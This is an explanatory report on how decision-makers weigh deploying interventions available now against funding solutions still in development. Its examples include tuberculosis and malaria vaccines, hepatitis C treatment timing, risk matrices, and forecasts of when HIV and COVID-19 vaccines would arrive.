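# Choosing between interventions available now and technical solutions still in development

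## The choice and its terms

When governments, hospitals, charities and companies act against a harm, they often have to decide how much to put into a measure that partly works now and how much into one still in development, which should work better but may come late or never. This is a problem of priority setting. It comes up in medicine, climate policy, road safety and the safety of artificial intelligence, and health economists have worked out much of the method for handling it.

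An *available intervention* is one that people can use now and that has a measured effect, even if that effect is partial. A *promised solution* is a technical solution still in development. Its developers expect it to work better, but its completion date and chance of success are uncertain.

Tuberculosis (TB) is a current example of this choice. The World Health Organization estimates that 10.6 million people developed the disease in 2025 and 1.1 million died of it, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). Treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000, yet health services failed to diagnose or report 2.2 million of the 2025 cases. The only licensed vaccine, BCG, is more than a century old. It protects infants and young children against severe forms of the disease, but the protection wanes.

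New tuberculosis vaccines for adolescents and adults may become available from 2029. *New 'Blockbuster' Tuberculosis Vaccines Could Save Seven Million Lives by 2050* (2026), a release from Gavi, the alliance that helps lower-income countries vaccinate their children, estimates that they could save up to 7.3 million lives between 2030 and 2050. The estimate comes from preliminary modelling that assumes 50% efficacy in people with and without prior infection. The Indian Express' *Gates MRI, SII tie-up for manufacture TB vaccine candidate* reports that one candidate, M72/AS01E, gave about 50% protection over three years in a trial with 3,575 participants. That result applies only to HIV-negative adults who were already infected, and a trial with 20,000 participants has yet to confirm it.

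### The four choices

A decision-maker can deploy the available intervention now, fund development of the promised solution, do both, or wait. Waiting means keeping the money until the promised solution arrives or fails.

People who run health programmes in poor countries have long favoured deploying existing tools. A Devpolicy (2016) opinion piece critical of that habit described a rule to "make do with what we have", under which scarce funds go to getting existing tools to as many people as possible and inventing better ones is left to others. Research funders have instead favoured new tools. *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact* (Leroy, Habicht and colleagues, 2007) found that 97% of grants for research on childhood mortality went to developing new technologies, which could reduce child deaths by 22%, about a third of what full use of existing ones could achieve.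 The two accounts describe different budgets, so both can be right, and a country can suffer from both habits at once.

Boyle, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Achieving a "Grand Convergence" in Global Health*, modelled a programme that scales up proven measures in poorer countries and adds US$3 billion a year for research, which would double the world's spending on research for those countries. Compared with a future in which coverage barely changes, they projected more than 60 million fewer deaths in low-income countries between 2016 and 2030, and 70 million fewer in lower-middle-income countries. To estimate the share that comes from new tools, they took a 2% yearly fall in child deaths, which earlier research had linked to the adoption of new technology, and assumed it would continue. They also assumed that new tools would avert deaths at the same cost as old ones. A funder can therefore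 use the model to estimate what a combined programme might cost and achieve if research delivers at its past pace, but not to predict whether any particular solution will arrive.

### When the choices compete

The four choices exclude one another only when they draw on the same money, people, political attention or patients. People arguing about "today's tools" versus "tomorrow's tools" often don't check for this overlap.

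Available interventions and research on new ones compete most obviously for money. *The SIGHT Fund*, a proposal from GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for health research, argued that programme leaders at the United States Agency for International Development had to fund both health programmes and research from the same limited resources, and often chose short-term results. It proposed a separate fund. GHTC has an interest in that remedy, but it is right, as far as it goes, that sharing a budget made the choice hard.

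Woods, Rothery and colleagues (2018), in *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health*, illustrate the same point with numbers. They measure health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In their example, a research project averts a net 1,025 DALYs across two countries. If the project cost its funder $1 million, the same sum spent on ordinary care would avert 5,000 DALYs, nearly five times as many, in a country where $200 averts one. Woods and colleagues point out that this comparison matters only if the funder is free to spend research money on care. If the rules forbid that, the project should be compared only with other research projects.

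A clinical trial with international funding still needs local staff, equipment and premises, and staff can be scarcer than money. In an illustration by Woods and colleagues that counts these local resources, the research does net harm to one group of patients, because better knowledge averts 20 DALYs while the local resources it takes would have averted 50. Political attention can also run short, since the expectation of a later solution may weaken action now, an effect known as *displacement*.

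In tuberculosis, the budgets for available interventions and for those still in development overlap only partly. The Serum Institute of India expects to put more than US$100 million of its own money into readiness to make M72/AS01E before the large trial has reported. Clinics probably would not have received that money otherwise. But a government or donor with a million uncommitted dollars does have to choose, because both care and research are short of funds. Prevention, diagnosis and treatment in low- and middle-income countries received US$6.6 billion in 2025 against a yearly target of US$22 billion for 2027, according to Vidal's *Tuberculose* (2026). TB research received US$1.2 billion in 2023 against a target of US$5 billion.

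The least familiar kind of competition is over patients. In 1996 the only approved drug for chronic hepatitis C, a viral infection that slowly damages the liver, was interferon. It cleared the virus in 11% of patients, while a later combination of two drugs cleared it in 42%. In *Taking account of future technology in cost effectiveness analysis*, Salomon, Weinstein and Goldie (2004) asked whether a patient in 1996 should have taken interferon or waited for the combination. A conventional analysis compares interferon with no treatment, and on that basis it looked like good value at $8,700 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). But when they assumed the patient knew the combination would be available within three years, waiting gave more health at a lower cost, even though the model let patients whom interferon had failed take the combination later.

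Waiting came out ahead because the first drug rarely worked, the average patient lost the equivalent of 18 healthy days to its side effects, and the disease moved slowly enough that a three-year wait did limited damage. When Salomon and colleagues made the better treatment's arrival uncertain, waiting still produced better health at lower cost as long as the chance of arrival was above 50%. They said the approach is less relevant to conditions that need urgent treatment, such as acute kidney failure, and to conditions for which current treatment already works well.

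Doctors later faced the same question with a newer generation of hepatitis C drugs, when simpler and better tolerated treatment seemed about two years away. *Managing HIV/hepatitis C co-infection in the era of direct acting antivirals* based the decision on how risky waiting was for each patient. People with little liver scarring could safely wait. People with advanced scarring were candidates for immediate treatment, because they faced serious complications and the available drugs could cure some of them.

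### Basic concepts

The *cost of delay* is the harm people suffer between now and when a measure takes effect. For a decision-maker considering a postponement, the relevant part is the harm the measure would have averted in that time. This may be close to zero for a hepatitis patient with a healthy liver, but it may be death for a person with undiagnosed tuberculosis.

The *arrival date* is the date on which a promised solution is usable at scale. It can be well after invention or approval, so a forecast that stops at approval may be too early. Gavi thinks the first new TB vaccine could be approved by the end of the decade, but that several things could still delay its widespread use. Official recommendations might cover only the highest-risk groups, there might be too little money to buy doses, and manufacturers might put off building capacity because they cannot be sure of demand.

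Nobody knows when a technical solution will arrive, so it is better to treat the arrival date as a probability distribution, with a chance for each possible year and for "never". People who plan around a single announced date in effect set the chance of "never" to zero. In economic evaluation, the more common mistake is to leave future treatments out because their odds are hard to estimate. Salomon and colleagues observed that analysts who do this give each of those treatments a probability of zero.

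*Discounting* means giving less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. Salomon and colleagues give 3–5% a year as the standard rate in cost-effectiveness analysis. A death averted ten years from now counts for about 0.74 of a death averted today at 3%, and about 0.61 at 5%. Discounting therefore favours interventions that work sooner. Some people reject discounting for lives because they think a death in ten years is as great a loss as a death now. They can run the same calculations with a rate of zero.

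Two measures are *substitutes* if one replaces the other, and *complements* if both remain useful together. Combination therapy was largely a substitute for interferon alone, while new TB vaccines would complement diagnosis and treatment. Emily Kobayashi, who directs vaccine programmes at Gavi, argues in allAfrica's *New TB Vaccines Could Save Millions, but Africa Must Prepare Now* that closing the gaps in TB control will take both stronger delivery of proven measures and new tools. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) supports the need for new tools. Its targets for 2035 are 90% fewer new cases and 95% fewer deaths than in 2015, and WHO considers them achievable only with breakthroughs such as a widely used new vaccine.

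With substitutes, much depends on whether early adopters can switch later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how companies adopt AI, and one of its results applies more widely. Faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive relative to waiting, especially when the installed system is hard to upgrade piece by piece. If an early adopter can take up most of the later improvement, deploying at once keeps much of its advantage. Keeping a decision open until more is known also has its own value, which economists call *option value*.

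### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay fixed wherever it returns.

- A disease kills 10,000 people a year.
- The available intervention averts 30% of the deaths (a = 0.3), or 3,000 a year.
- The promised solution would avert 80% (b = 0.8), or 8,000 a year, and would replace the available intervention. Its arrival would therefore save 5,000 more people a year than the available intervention does.
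- There is an 80% chance that the promised solution can work at all (p = 0.8).
- If it can work, it arrives at a rate of 10% a year (λ = 0.1). This *arrival rate* is the chance per year that the solution arrives, given that it can work and has not arrived yet.
- The discount rate is 3% a year (r = 0.03).

The promised solution has a probability p of 80% that it can work at all. If it can, it arrives at a constant rate λ, with an average wait of ten years. The chance that it is in use by year t is then p × (1 − e^(−λt)), which is 31% after five years, 51% after ten and 69% after twenty, and never exceeds 80%.

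Suppose one budget can pay for deployment or development but not both, and nobody else will pay for either. The table gives expected deaths averted over three periods, discounted at 3%. Its last column shows the result if separate budgets pay for each, so that patients get the available intervention until the promised solution replaces it.

| Period counted | Deploy only | Develop only | Both, with separate money |
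|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25,900 | 19,500 | 38,100 |
| 20 years | 45,100 | 50,700 | 76,800 |
| 30 years | 59,300 | 78,400 | 108,300 |

"Always use what exists" fails in the second and third rows. A decision-maker with one budget who cares about the next 30 years would expect to save about 19,000 fewer lives by spending it all on deployment. "Always wait for the better thing" fails in the first row, where deployment is ahead by 6,400. It also fails in every row if someone else pays for development and deployment does not slow it down. A health ministry that waits then gets the "develop only" result and keeps its own money, but it fails to prevent about 18,600 deaths in the first ten years and does not speed up development.

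Under a single budget, the ranking reverses at about 16 years, or about 14 without discounting, so the choice of period can decide the outcome before anyone discusses the technology. *Setting research priorities to reduce global mortality from preterm birth* is a real example. The experts in that exercise were working towards a United Nations target for 2015. They gave priority to research on access to existing measures and their delivery, and acknowledged that the deadline had steered the exercise away from long-term solutions with the greatest potential.

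The table also leaves out that real budgets can be split, that early spending may be impossible to recover, and that the values of p and λ are usually disputed. A decision-maker therefore has to work in steps. The first steps are to rank the risks, measure what the available interventions achieve, and forecast whether and when the promised solution will arrive. The decision-maker then calculates whether to act or wait, checks which commitments nobody can undo, and adds a *hedge*, meaning extra action now that limits the loss if the promised solution fails. The last steps are to divide the budget and name in advance the observations that will lead the decision-maker to reconsider the ranking.

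## Ranking risks and the measures available now

A decision-maker first ranks harms by expected loss, then ranks measures by how much harm the next dollar spent on each would avert. The two rankings can differ, because a large harm may have no affordable remedy while a smaller one has a cheap remedy that still reaches few people.

### Ranking harms by expected loss

The expected loss from a risk is the chance that it happens multiplied by the harm if it does. A 10% chance per year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people has an expected loss of 100 deaths a year.

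Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead. They sort probability into a few bands along one side of a grid and severity along the other, then colour each cell, usually green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high. The method is quick and doesn't require exact numbers. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

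A hypothetical regulator uses a grid that classes each risk's likelihood and death toll as high or low. A likelihood above 50% a year is high, as is a toll above 500 deaths. Risks that are high on just one measure are rated medium, and risks that are low on both are rated low.

| Invented risk | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
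| A | 65% | 100 | Medium | 65 |
| B | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |

The regulator would deal with A first, although B has more than twice the expected loss.

Such errors are most common when frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as they often are in practice. Cox studied risks whose frequency falls in a straight line as severity rises. A and B lie on one such line, where the chance starts at 75% and falls by one percentage point for every ten extra deaths. Every medium-rated risk on that line has an expected loss below 125 deaths, and every low-rated one has an expected loss of 125 or more. If the regulator used the matrix to compare a medium-rated risk with a low-rated one, the answer would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. This is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such risks.

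Better colouring of a risk matrix helps only a little. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's proof, explains why geometrically. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so every cell mixes larger and smaller risks. Cox set three modest conditions: every red risk must exceed every green one, a small increase must not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets them, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red and the rest yellow. Even under this scheme, if both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, a green risk can be as large as 0.33 and a yellow one as small as 0.11.

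It is less clear how much Cox's problem matters in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, so the conditions for the problem were present. The matrix still separated medium risks from low ones correctly, and it put risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added artificial data points. However, its green category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them. A matrix may be good enough to set aside trivial risks, but people who have even rough numbers for probability and harm should multiply the two.

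### Ranking measures by the next step

To decide which measures to buy, a decision-maker needs to know each one's *cost-effectiveness ratio*, not just the size of the harm. This ratio is the measure's extra cost divided by the extra harm it averts, both measured against the next best option. A lower ratio is better. The calculation should cover the next step in expanding a measure, because the average over all spending so far can be misleading.

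Suppose the first $1 million spent on measure X averts 100 deaths and the second averts 30, while $1 million spent on measure Y averts 60. A funder with $2 million should spend $1 million on each, which averts 160 deaths, rather than spend it all on X, which averts 130. This holds even though X's average over the full $2 million, 65 deaths averted per million, is higher than Y's 60.

Repeating this comparison shows the order in which to expand the measures. The planner calculates the ratio for the next step of every measure, takes the step with the lowest ratio, then recalculates and continues until the money runs out. Recalculating is essential because one measure can change the value of another.

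Because the method chooses one step at a time, it could miss the best package when measures interact strongly. Two measures might eliminate a disease together even though neither looks best as the next step. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, raised a related objection to funding projects from the top of a priority list down. If the uncertain benefits of several projects rise and fall together, this approach does not give the greatest reduction in risk for the money. For example, two malaria measures that use the same insecticide may both fail when mosquitoes become resistant to it. In such cases, Cox recommends comparing whole portfolios instead of ranking projects one by one.

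### How a transmission model estimates deaths averted

Malaria caused about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price*, and about 74% of those who died were children under five. The established measures against it include insecticide-treated bed nets, insecticide sprayed on indoor walls, prompt treatment, and *seasonal malaria chemoprevention* (giving young children preventive drugs during the months of highest transmission). Two vaccines, RTS,S and R21, are now available as well. While RTS,S was still in development, researchers had to compare it with the older measures before anyone knew its price.

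Their comparisons rely on transmission models because a trial measures how well a product worked in one place, while a ministry wants to know how many deaths it would avert elsewhere. A rough estimate is the number of deaths multiplied by coverage, the share of people at risk whom the measure reaches, and by *efficacy*, the share of cases or deaths it prevents among the people who use it. In this report's main invented example, the available intervention averts 30% of deaths, which is what a measure with 60% efficacy would avert if it reached half the people at risk.

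For an infectious disease, this product leaves out too much. *Prioritizing the scale-up of interventions for malaria control and elimination* (Winskill, Walker and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that follows simulated people from birth. Infectious mosquitoes bite these people, some of whom fall ill, receive treatment or die. Survivors build up immunity, and mosquitoes pick up the parasite from infected people. The difference between runs with and without a measure is the estimate of the cases or deaths it averts.

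Several things then move the estimate away from the simple product:

- **Waning efficacy.** In its main trial, RTS,S prevented about 56% of malaria cases among children aged 5–17 months in the year after the third dose, but 36% over four years. The model therefore needs the rate at which protection fades.
- **Indirect protection.** A treated net shields the sleeper and also kills mosquitoes that would have bitten the neighbours. RTS,S protects only the vaccinated child.
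- **Diminishing returns.** The last households are the hardest to reach, and some receive more nets than they need. The benefit of a further step can also shrink once other measures have prevented many of the cases.
- **Resistance.** Until 2019 every treated net relied on one class of insecticide, the pyrethroids, and mosquitoes that survive pyrethroids are now widespread in Africa.

To measure the loss from resistance, researchers have volunteers sleep under different nets in experimental huts, and count how many of the wild mosquitoes that fly in die and how many feed. *The epidemiological benefit of pyrethroid–pyrrole insecticide treated nets against malaria* (Churcher, Stopard and colleagues, 2024) combines such counts from across Africa and uses them in a transmission model to study a newer net that adds a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr. It estimates that the newer net kills 87% of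 the mosquitoes that enter a hut where ordinary nets kill half, and 59% where resistance is so strong that ordinary nets kill only 20%.

They also checked the model against two large trials. In Tanzania, the model predicted that switching to the newer nets would reduce cases by 52% over two years, and the trial found a 50% reduction. In Benin, the model predicted a 74% reduction over three years, but the trial found 36%. The uncertainty range for the Benin prediction, 26% to 94%, included the trial result, but a range that wide is little help to a ministry choosing between two products with similar prices.

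Trials can also mislead. Many participants in both countries went back to ordinary nets before the trials ended. Churcher and colleagues estimated that in Tanzania the switch would have averted 56% of cases over three years, instead of 40%, if everyone had kept using the new nets. A planner therefore has to ask whether people in a real programme would use the product more or less consistently than trial participants did.

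### Comparing the first malaria vaccine with older measures

*Modelling the cost-effectiveness of introducing the RTS,S malaria vaccine* (2017) compared RTS,S with expanding the use of nets, spraying and seasonal drugs. Winskill, Walker and colleagues simulated 272 kinds of African setting, which differed in how common malaria was, when it rained and how the local mosquitoes behaved. Starting from no coverage, they repeatedly chose the step with the lowest cost per case averted over ten years. RTS,S had no published price, so they assumed $5 a dose, or about $39 per fully vaccinated child, compared with $7 per net delivered.

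In the malaria model used by Winskill and colleagues, nets came first in most settings. If each extra person cost the same to reach, it made sense to raise net use to 75%, the model's maximum, before adding anything else. Spraying or seasonal drugs usually came next, and the RTS,S vaccine later. When the model allowed for the rising cost of high coverage, in most places another measure became more cost-effective than expanding net use beyond 55–65%. Many African countries had already reached about that level by 2015, so it was more useful for them to ask what to add to nets.

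At prices below $3 a dose, RTS,S became comparable in cost-effectiveness to spraying and seasonal drugs. Nets remained more cost-effective than RTS,S in about half the settings, even when the vaccine was priced below $1 a dose.

The 2019 study counted deaths instead of cases, added treatment to the options and left out spraying. Nets again came first, followed by treatment and preventive drugs, with RTS,S late in the order. The order mattered because nets prevented cases, which left fewer people needing treatment and made it cheaper to treat a larger share of patients. In places with little malaria, this saving ended sooner and treatment entered the order earlier.

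Both studies ignored insecticide resistance, which probably made nets look better than they were. In September 2022 Topazian, Schmit and colleagues, also at Imperial College London, included resistance in *Modelling The Relative Cost-Effectiveness Of The Rts,S Vaccine*. They also let countries in the model choose an improved net containing piperonyl butoxide (PBO), a chemical that restores some of the pyrethroids' effect. By then RTS,S was priced at €9.30 a dose, which they treated as $9.30, nearly double the earlier assumption. The table shows their median estimates and the range containing the middle half of results.

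| Next measure | Cost per DALY averted | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal drugs | $23 | $17–32 |
| Switching to PBO nets | $50 | $22–116 |
| Raising net use by 10% | $68 | $26–157 |
| RTS,S, timed to the malaria season | $169 | $130–224 |
| RTS,S, given by age | $193 | $150–257 |

At least one other option was better value than RTS,S in 86% of the scenarios. Topazian and colleagues warn that this does not mean 86% of countries, because they did not weight the scenarios by how many people live in such conditions.

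The exceptions are more useful to a planner than the overall percentage. In places with malaria all year round, the RTS,S vaccine was the best next step in 1% of scenarios where nobody used nets, but in 29% of those where 75% of people did. It did best where malaria was very common and both nets and seasonal drugs already had high coverage. A ministry in such a place could reasonably put the vaccine first, even if a neighbouring country facing the same disease and vaccine price was right to buy nets.

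The order also depends on who is counted. Topazian and colleagues point to another model, for Ghana, in which RTS,S came before seasonal drugs. That model focused on children, whereas the earlier Imperial work covered the whole population and so counted the protection nets give adults.

### A cheaper vaccine changes the comparison

R21, a newer malaria vaccine, resembles RTS,S but costs less. 1DaySooner's *New cost-effectiveness analysis comparing malaria vaccines with existing interventions* estimated its cost at $39 per DALY averted in 2024 dollars, compared with $129 for RTS,S. That is practically equal to the $38 for nets, the best older measure on these figures.

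The two pooled averages are weaker evidence than they look. They come from researchers at 1DaySooner, which campaigns for a faster rollout of R21. The researchers converted results from separate studies into the same currency, but the studies still differed in where they took place, whom they counted and what they assumed. The middle half of Topazian and colleagues' estimates for expanding the use of nets ran from $26 to $157, so a one-dollar gap between the averages is not meaningful.

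SoGive, a group that analyses charities, published a much less favourable first impression. It suggested that malaria vaccines might be ten times less cost-effective than nets or seasonal drugs, because a course of R21 cost about $25 per child and a net about $2.18 per person protected. SoGive called this estimate very rough and gave a 90% range from vaccines being about three times better to a hundred times worse.

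The president of 1DaySooner replied that the comparison ignored age. Only about 15–20% of the people under nets are younger than five, but that age group suffers about three-quarters of malaria deaths. If only young children counted, protecting one with a net would cost roughly $11–15, and the tenfold gap would shrink to about twofold. This overcorrects somewhat, since nets also save older people and kill mosquitoes. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, commented that nets and seasonal drugs were probably still more cost-effective than the vaccines, but not by a factor of ten, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

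Comparing trial results can also exaggerate R21's advantage over RTS,S. One R21 trial found 77% efficacy after a year, against about 56% for RTS,S, but the R21 trial gave its doses just before the malaria season. *Bharat Biotech to cut malaria vaccine price by 40% under Gavi deal* (Koul, 2026) reports that the company, which now makes RTS,S, claims about 75% efficacy for it when health workers time the doses that way. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from timing.

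### Prices, rollout and funding in 2025–2026

Both vaccines should soon become cheaper. In November 2025 Gavi and UNICEF, the UN children's agency that buys the doses, agreed to cut the price of R21 from $3.90 to $2.99 a dose. The new price should take effect in late 2026 or early 2027 (Ravelo, 2025, *UNICEF, Gavi deal slashes malaria vaccine price to $2.99 per dose*). An October 2026 agreement would cut the price of RTS,S from €9.30 to €5.50 by early 2027 if a new factory passes WHO's quality review and the maker meets other conditions.

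The RTS,S price cut probably won't make that vaccine the first choice in most places. Topazian and colleagues' cost of $13.63 a dose included $4.33 for supplies and delivery, which the agreement does not change. Putting €5.50 into their figures, at their exchange rate, lowers the cost per DALY to roughly $120–140, still well above their estimates for nets and seasonal drugs. R21 is more likely to change the ranking. An Imperial College preprint estimated $33–36 per DALY, assuming $3 a dose, which is almost exactly the price now agreed. But SoGive understood that members of the R21 trial team had co-written the preprint, so an independent estimate would be valuable.

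Countries are already using malaria vaccines while the ranking remains unsettled. allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Announce Equitable Pricing Deal for Malaria Vaccine* (2025) reported that UNICEF had delivered more than 40 million doses by November 2025. By October 2026, it had delivered more than 74 million. Vaccination is now routine in 25 African countries that bear over 70% of the world's malaria burden. Money is the tighter constraint, as Gavi raised $3 billion less than its target in 2025, according to Club of Mozambique's *Gavi, Unicef sign deal to cut malaria vaccine price*, while international aid was falling.

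Gavi's money is for vaccines, so a ministry usually cannot spend it on nets. If Gavi pays for the doses, the ministry should compare the vaccine's benefit with the staff time and local money needed to deliver it, and will often be right to accept. A donor free to fund anything should compare a new vaccine with further expansion of nets or seasonal drugs, using the best current versions of those measures. In parts of Africa, that now means nets with a second insecticide, though their ranking depends on price. Churcher and colleagues found that in an area with much malaria and strong insecticide resistance, nets with chlorfenapyr were the best buy below $4.09 each if PBO nets cost $2.90.

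The 2017 comparison by Winskill and colleagues was useful because it included vaccine prices below the assumed $5 a dose. RTS,S first sold for nearly twice that price, and R21 later sold for less than $5. A planner who had treated the $5 price as certain would have ranked RTS,S too high and might not have noticed when a cheaper vaccine was worth reconsidering.

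## Forecasting whether and when a promised solution will arrive

To compare a promised solution with measures already in use, a decision-maker has to estimate the chance that it can work at all and how long it will take if it can. The invented example represents these with p (80%) and λ (10% a year). Real planners have to estimate both from little evidence, often with advice from people who want the project to go ahead.

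### A procedure for forecasting

A forecaster can work through five steps:

1. Define arrival as an event that anyone can check, such as clinics having enough doses for every adult.
2. Find comparable past projects, and work out what share succeeded and how long they took. This is the *base rate*.
3. Adjust the base rate for the stage the project has reached, and for anything that makes it easier or harder than the comparable projects.
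4. Set aside a probability for "never", and spread the rest over future years.
5. Add time for approval, manufacture and uptake, unless the base rate already includes it.

A forecast first needs a definition of arrival, because a solution can be approved months before it is widely available. US regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, but vaccines did not become widely available to American adults until 19 April 2021, according to *When will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine be widely available for adults* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts.

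A loose definition can also make a forecast impossible to score. Fortune (2020) reported that in July 2020 the prediction market Hypermind put the chance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve a vaccine that year at less than one in three. The FDA gave emergency authorisation in December but no full approval until August 2021, so the market leaned towards the correct outcome only if emergency authorisation does not count as approval.

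A forecast should include a separate probability that the solution never arrives, because "never" can't be averaged with dates. In a 2020 survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23.2% of doctors thought there would be no useful vaccine. Averaging the dates the other doctors gave would have left out this view.

The time to allow for manufacturing depends on the product's design. In August 2020, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu asked experts and trained forecasters how long it would take to make 100 million doses of a vaccine after approval (*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*). The median answer was 18 weeks for a vaccine based on DNA or RNA and 34 weeks for one that uses a harmless virus as a carrier. The forecasters were very unsure, with an 80% range of 5 to 51 weeks for the DNA or RNA type.

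### Base rates

Drug development has some of the best records of how often projects succeed. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group, phase II trials look for signs of benefit, and phase III trials measure the benefit in a large group. The biotechnology trade association BIO and two data firms followed 9,704 drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). The last column of the table is the product of the success rates of the remaining stages.

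| Stage the drug is entering | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 8% |
| Phase II | 29% | 15% |
| Phase III | 58% | 52% |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 91% |

A separate New York Times analysis also put the success rate of drugs entering clinical trials below 10%, according to *A coronavirus vaccine may take longer than 12 to 18 months* (2020).

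Vaccines against infectious diseases do better than drugs as a whole, at least when a company runs the programme. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2020) covers 2,544 vaccine programmes and estimates a 39.6% chance of approval for those with an industry sponsor and 6.8% for the rest. A forecaster can therefore get 7%, 8% or 40% for the same new vaccine depending on the comparison group, and should try several groups before settling on one.

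Engineers often describe maturity with *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principle) to 9 (the system has worked in real operation). The US Government Accountability Office compared weapons programmes in *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006). Development costs rose by an average of 4.8% over the first full estimate in programmes that started with mature technology, and by 34.9% in those that started with immature technology. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2008) found that the less ready a spacecraft's technology was at the start, the further its schedule slipped.

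The weapons and spacecraft studies help estimate when a solution will arrive, but not the chance that it never will. They cover programmes that a government had already judged feasible enough to fund, so their averages leave out ideas that didn't reach that stage.

Forecasts made decades ahead have a poor record outside a few fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list, and the panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both correct and on time. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications met that standard, compared with fewer than half in every other field. When experts call an innovation "very likely" within thirty years, a planner without better evidence might start from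 roughly even odds.

### The HIV vaccine forecast of 1984

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US secretary of health and human services, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She said that a vaccine should be "ready for testing in approximately two years" (MIT Technology Review, *The Long Fight Ahead*, 2010). Scientific American's *25 Years Later* counts her statement among the great failed forecasts by government officials.

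Taken literally, Heckler's forecast was about when testing would start, and it was off by about a year. A timeline in VAX Report, a bulletin on AIDS vaccine research, lists a first American trial in 1987, with 81 volunteers. In 1986 a French researcher had already injected himself and nine children in Zaire with a candidate vaccine, without his regulator's approval. The mistake was to treat the start of testing as a sign that a usable vaccine was close.

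The science journalist Judith Randal, a sceptic at the time, was also far too hopeful. She wrote that only "the wildest of optimists" expected an AIDS vaccine before 1990, and estimated that one was probably six to eight years away. There was still no vaccine in 1997, when President Clinton set a national goal of developing one within a decade.

The main trials since then ran as follows. Entries up to 2009 come from VAX Report, and most later ones from Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*.

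| Trial | Result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX (two trials, about 7,900 people) | No protection | 2003 |
| STEP (3,000 people) | Halted; the vaccine may have raised some men's risk | 2007 |
| RV144 (16,000 people) | About 31% lower risk of infection | 2009 |
| HVTN 702, a redesigned version of the RV144 vaccines | No protection | 2020 |
| Imbokodo | Halted for lack of effect | 2021 |
| Mosaico | Halted for lack of effect | 2023 |

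Even specialists could not predict which HIV vaccine candidate would do best. In 2004, 22 prominent researchers questioned the case for the RV144 trial in an article and argued that other candidates had a better chance. RV144 then became the only trial to show any protection. Because redesigned versions of its vaccine later failed, the researchers may have been right about the approach, and RV144's modest result may have been partly luck.

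There is no HIV vaccine as of 2026, though there is progress in animals. Researchers are trying to train the immune system in stages to make *broadly neutralising antibodies*, which work against many strains of the virus. Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that such a vaccine had, for the first time, produced protective antibody levels in a monkey with an ordinary immune system. Only one animal reached that level, and fewer than half responded at all. A related difficulty is that the immune system concentrates on the most conspicuous parts of HIV, which vary so much between strains that the resulting antibodies stop few of them. Several studies presented at the 2026 International AIDS Conference addressed this problem, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026).

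### The COVID-19 vaccine forecasts of 2020

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with COVID-19. In April 2020, Jacobson (2020) explained in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine* that vaccines usually took 10 to 15 years to reach the market, although experts he consulted thought 12 to 18 months plausible for this one. Thompson (2020) noted in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* that the record for an entirely new vaccine was at least four years. Akpan (2020), in *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year*, quoted an expert who said that even 18 months would be "absolutely unprecedented".

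Three groups then made forecasts that people can check. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, asked its network when the United States would have distributed enough doses for 25 million people, and Bloomberg Businessweek published the answers in *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. McAndrew and colleagues ran four monthly surveys and pooled estimates from a group that included 10 experts and 11 trained forecasters. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 vaccine specialists for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, and McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* gives the specialists' average dates.

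| Group and date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, 25 May | Doses for 25 million Americans | 9% by March 2021, 34% by September 2021, 63% by March 2022 | Early 2021 |
| McAndrew and colleagues, June | First approval in the US or EU | Median May 2021 | December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues, late June | Vaccine for people at highest risk | Best guess March/April 2021, soonest February 2021 | December 2020 |
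| Kane and colleagues, late June | Vaccine for the general public | Best guess September/October 2021, soonest June 2021 | April 2021 (US) |

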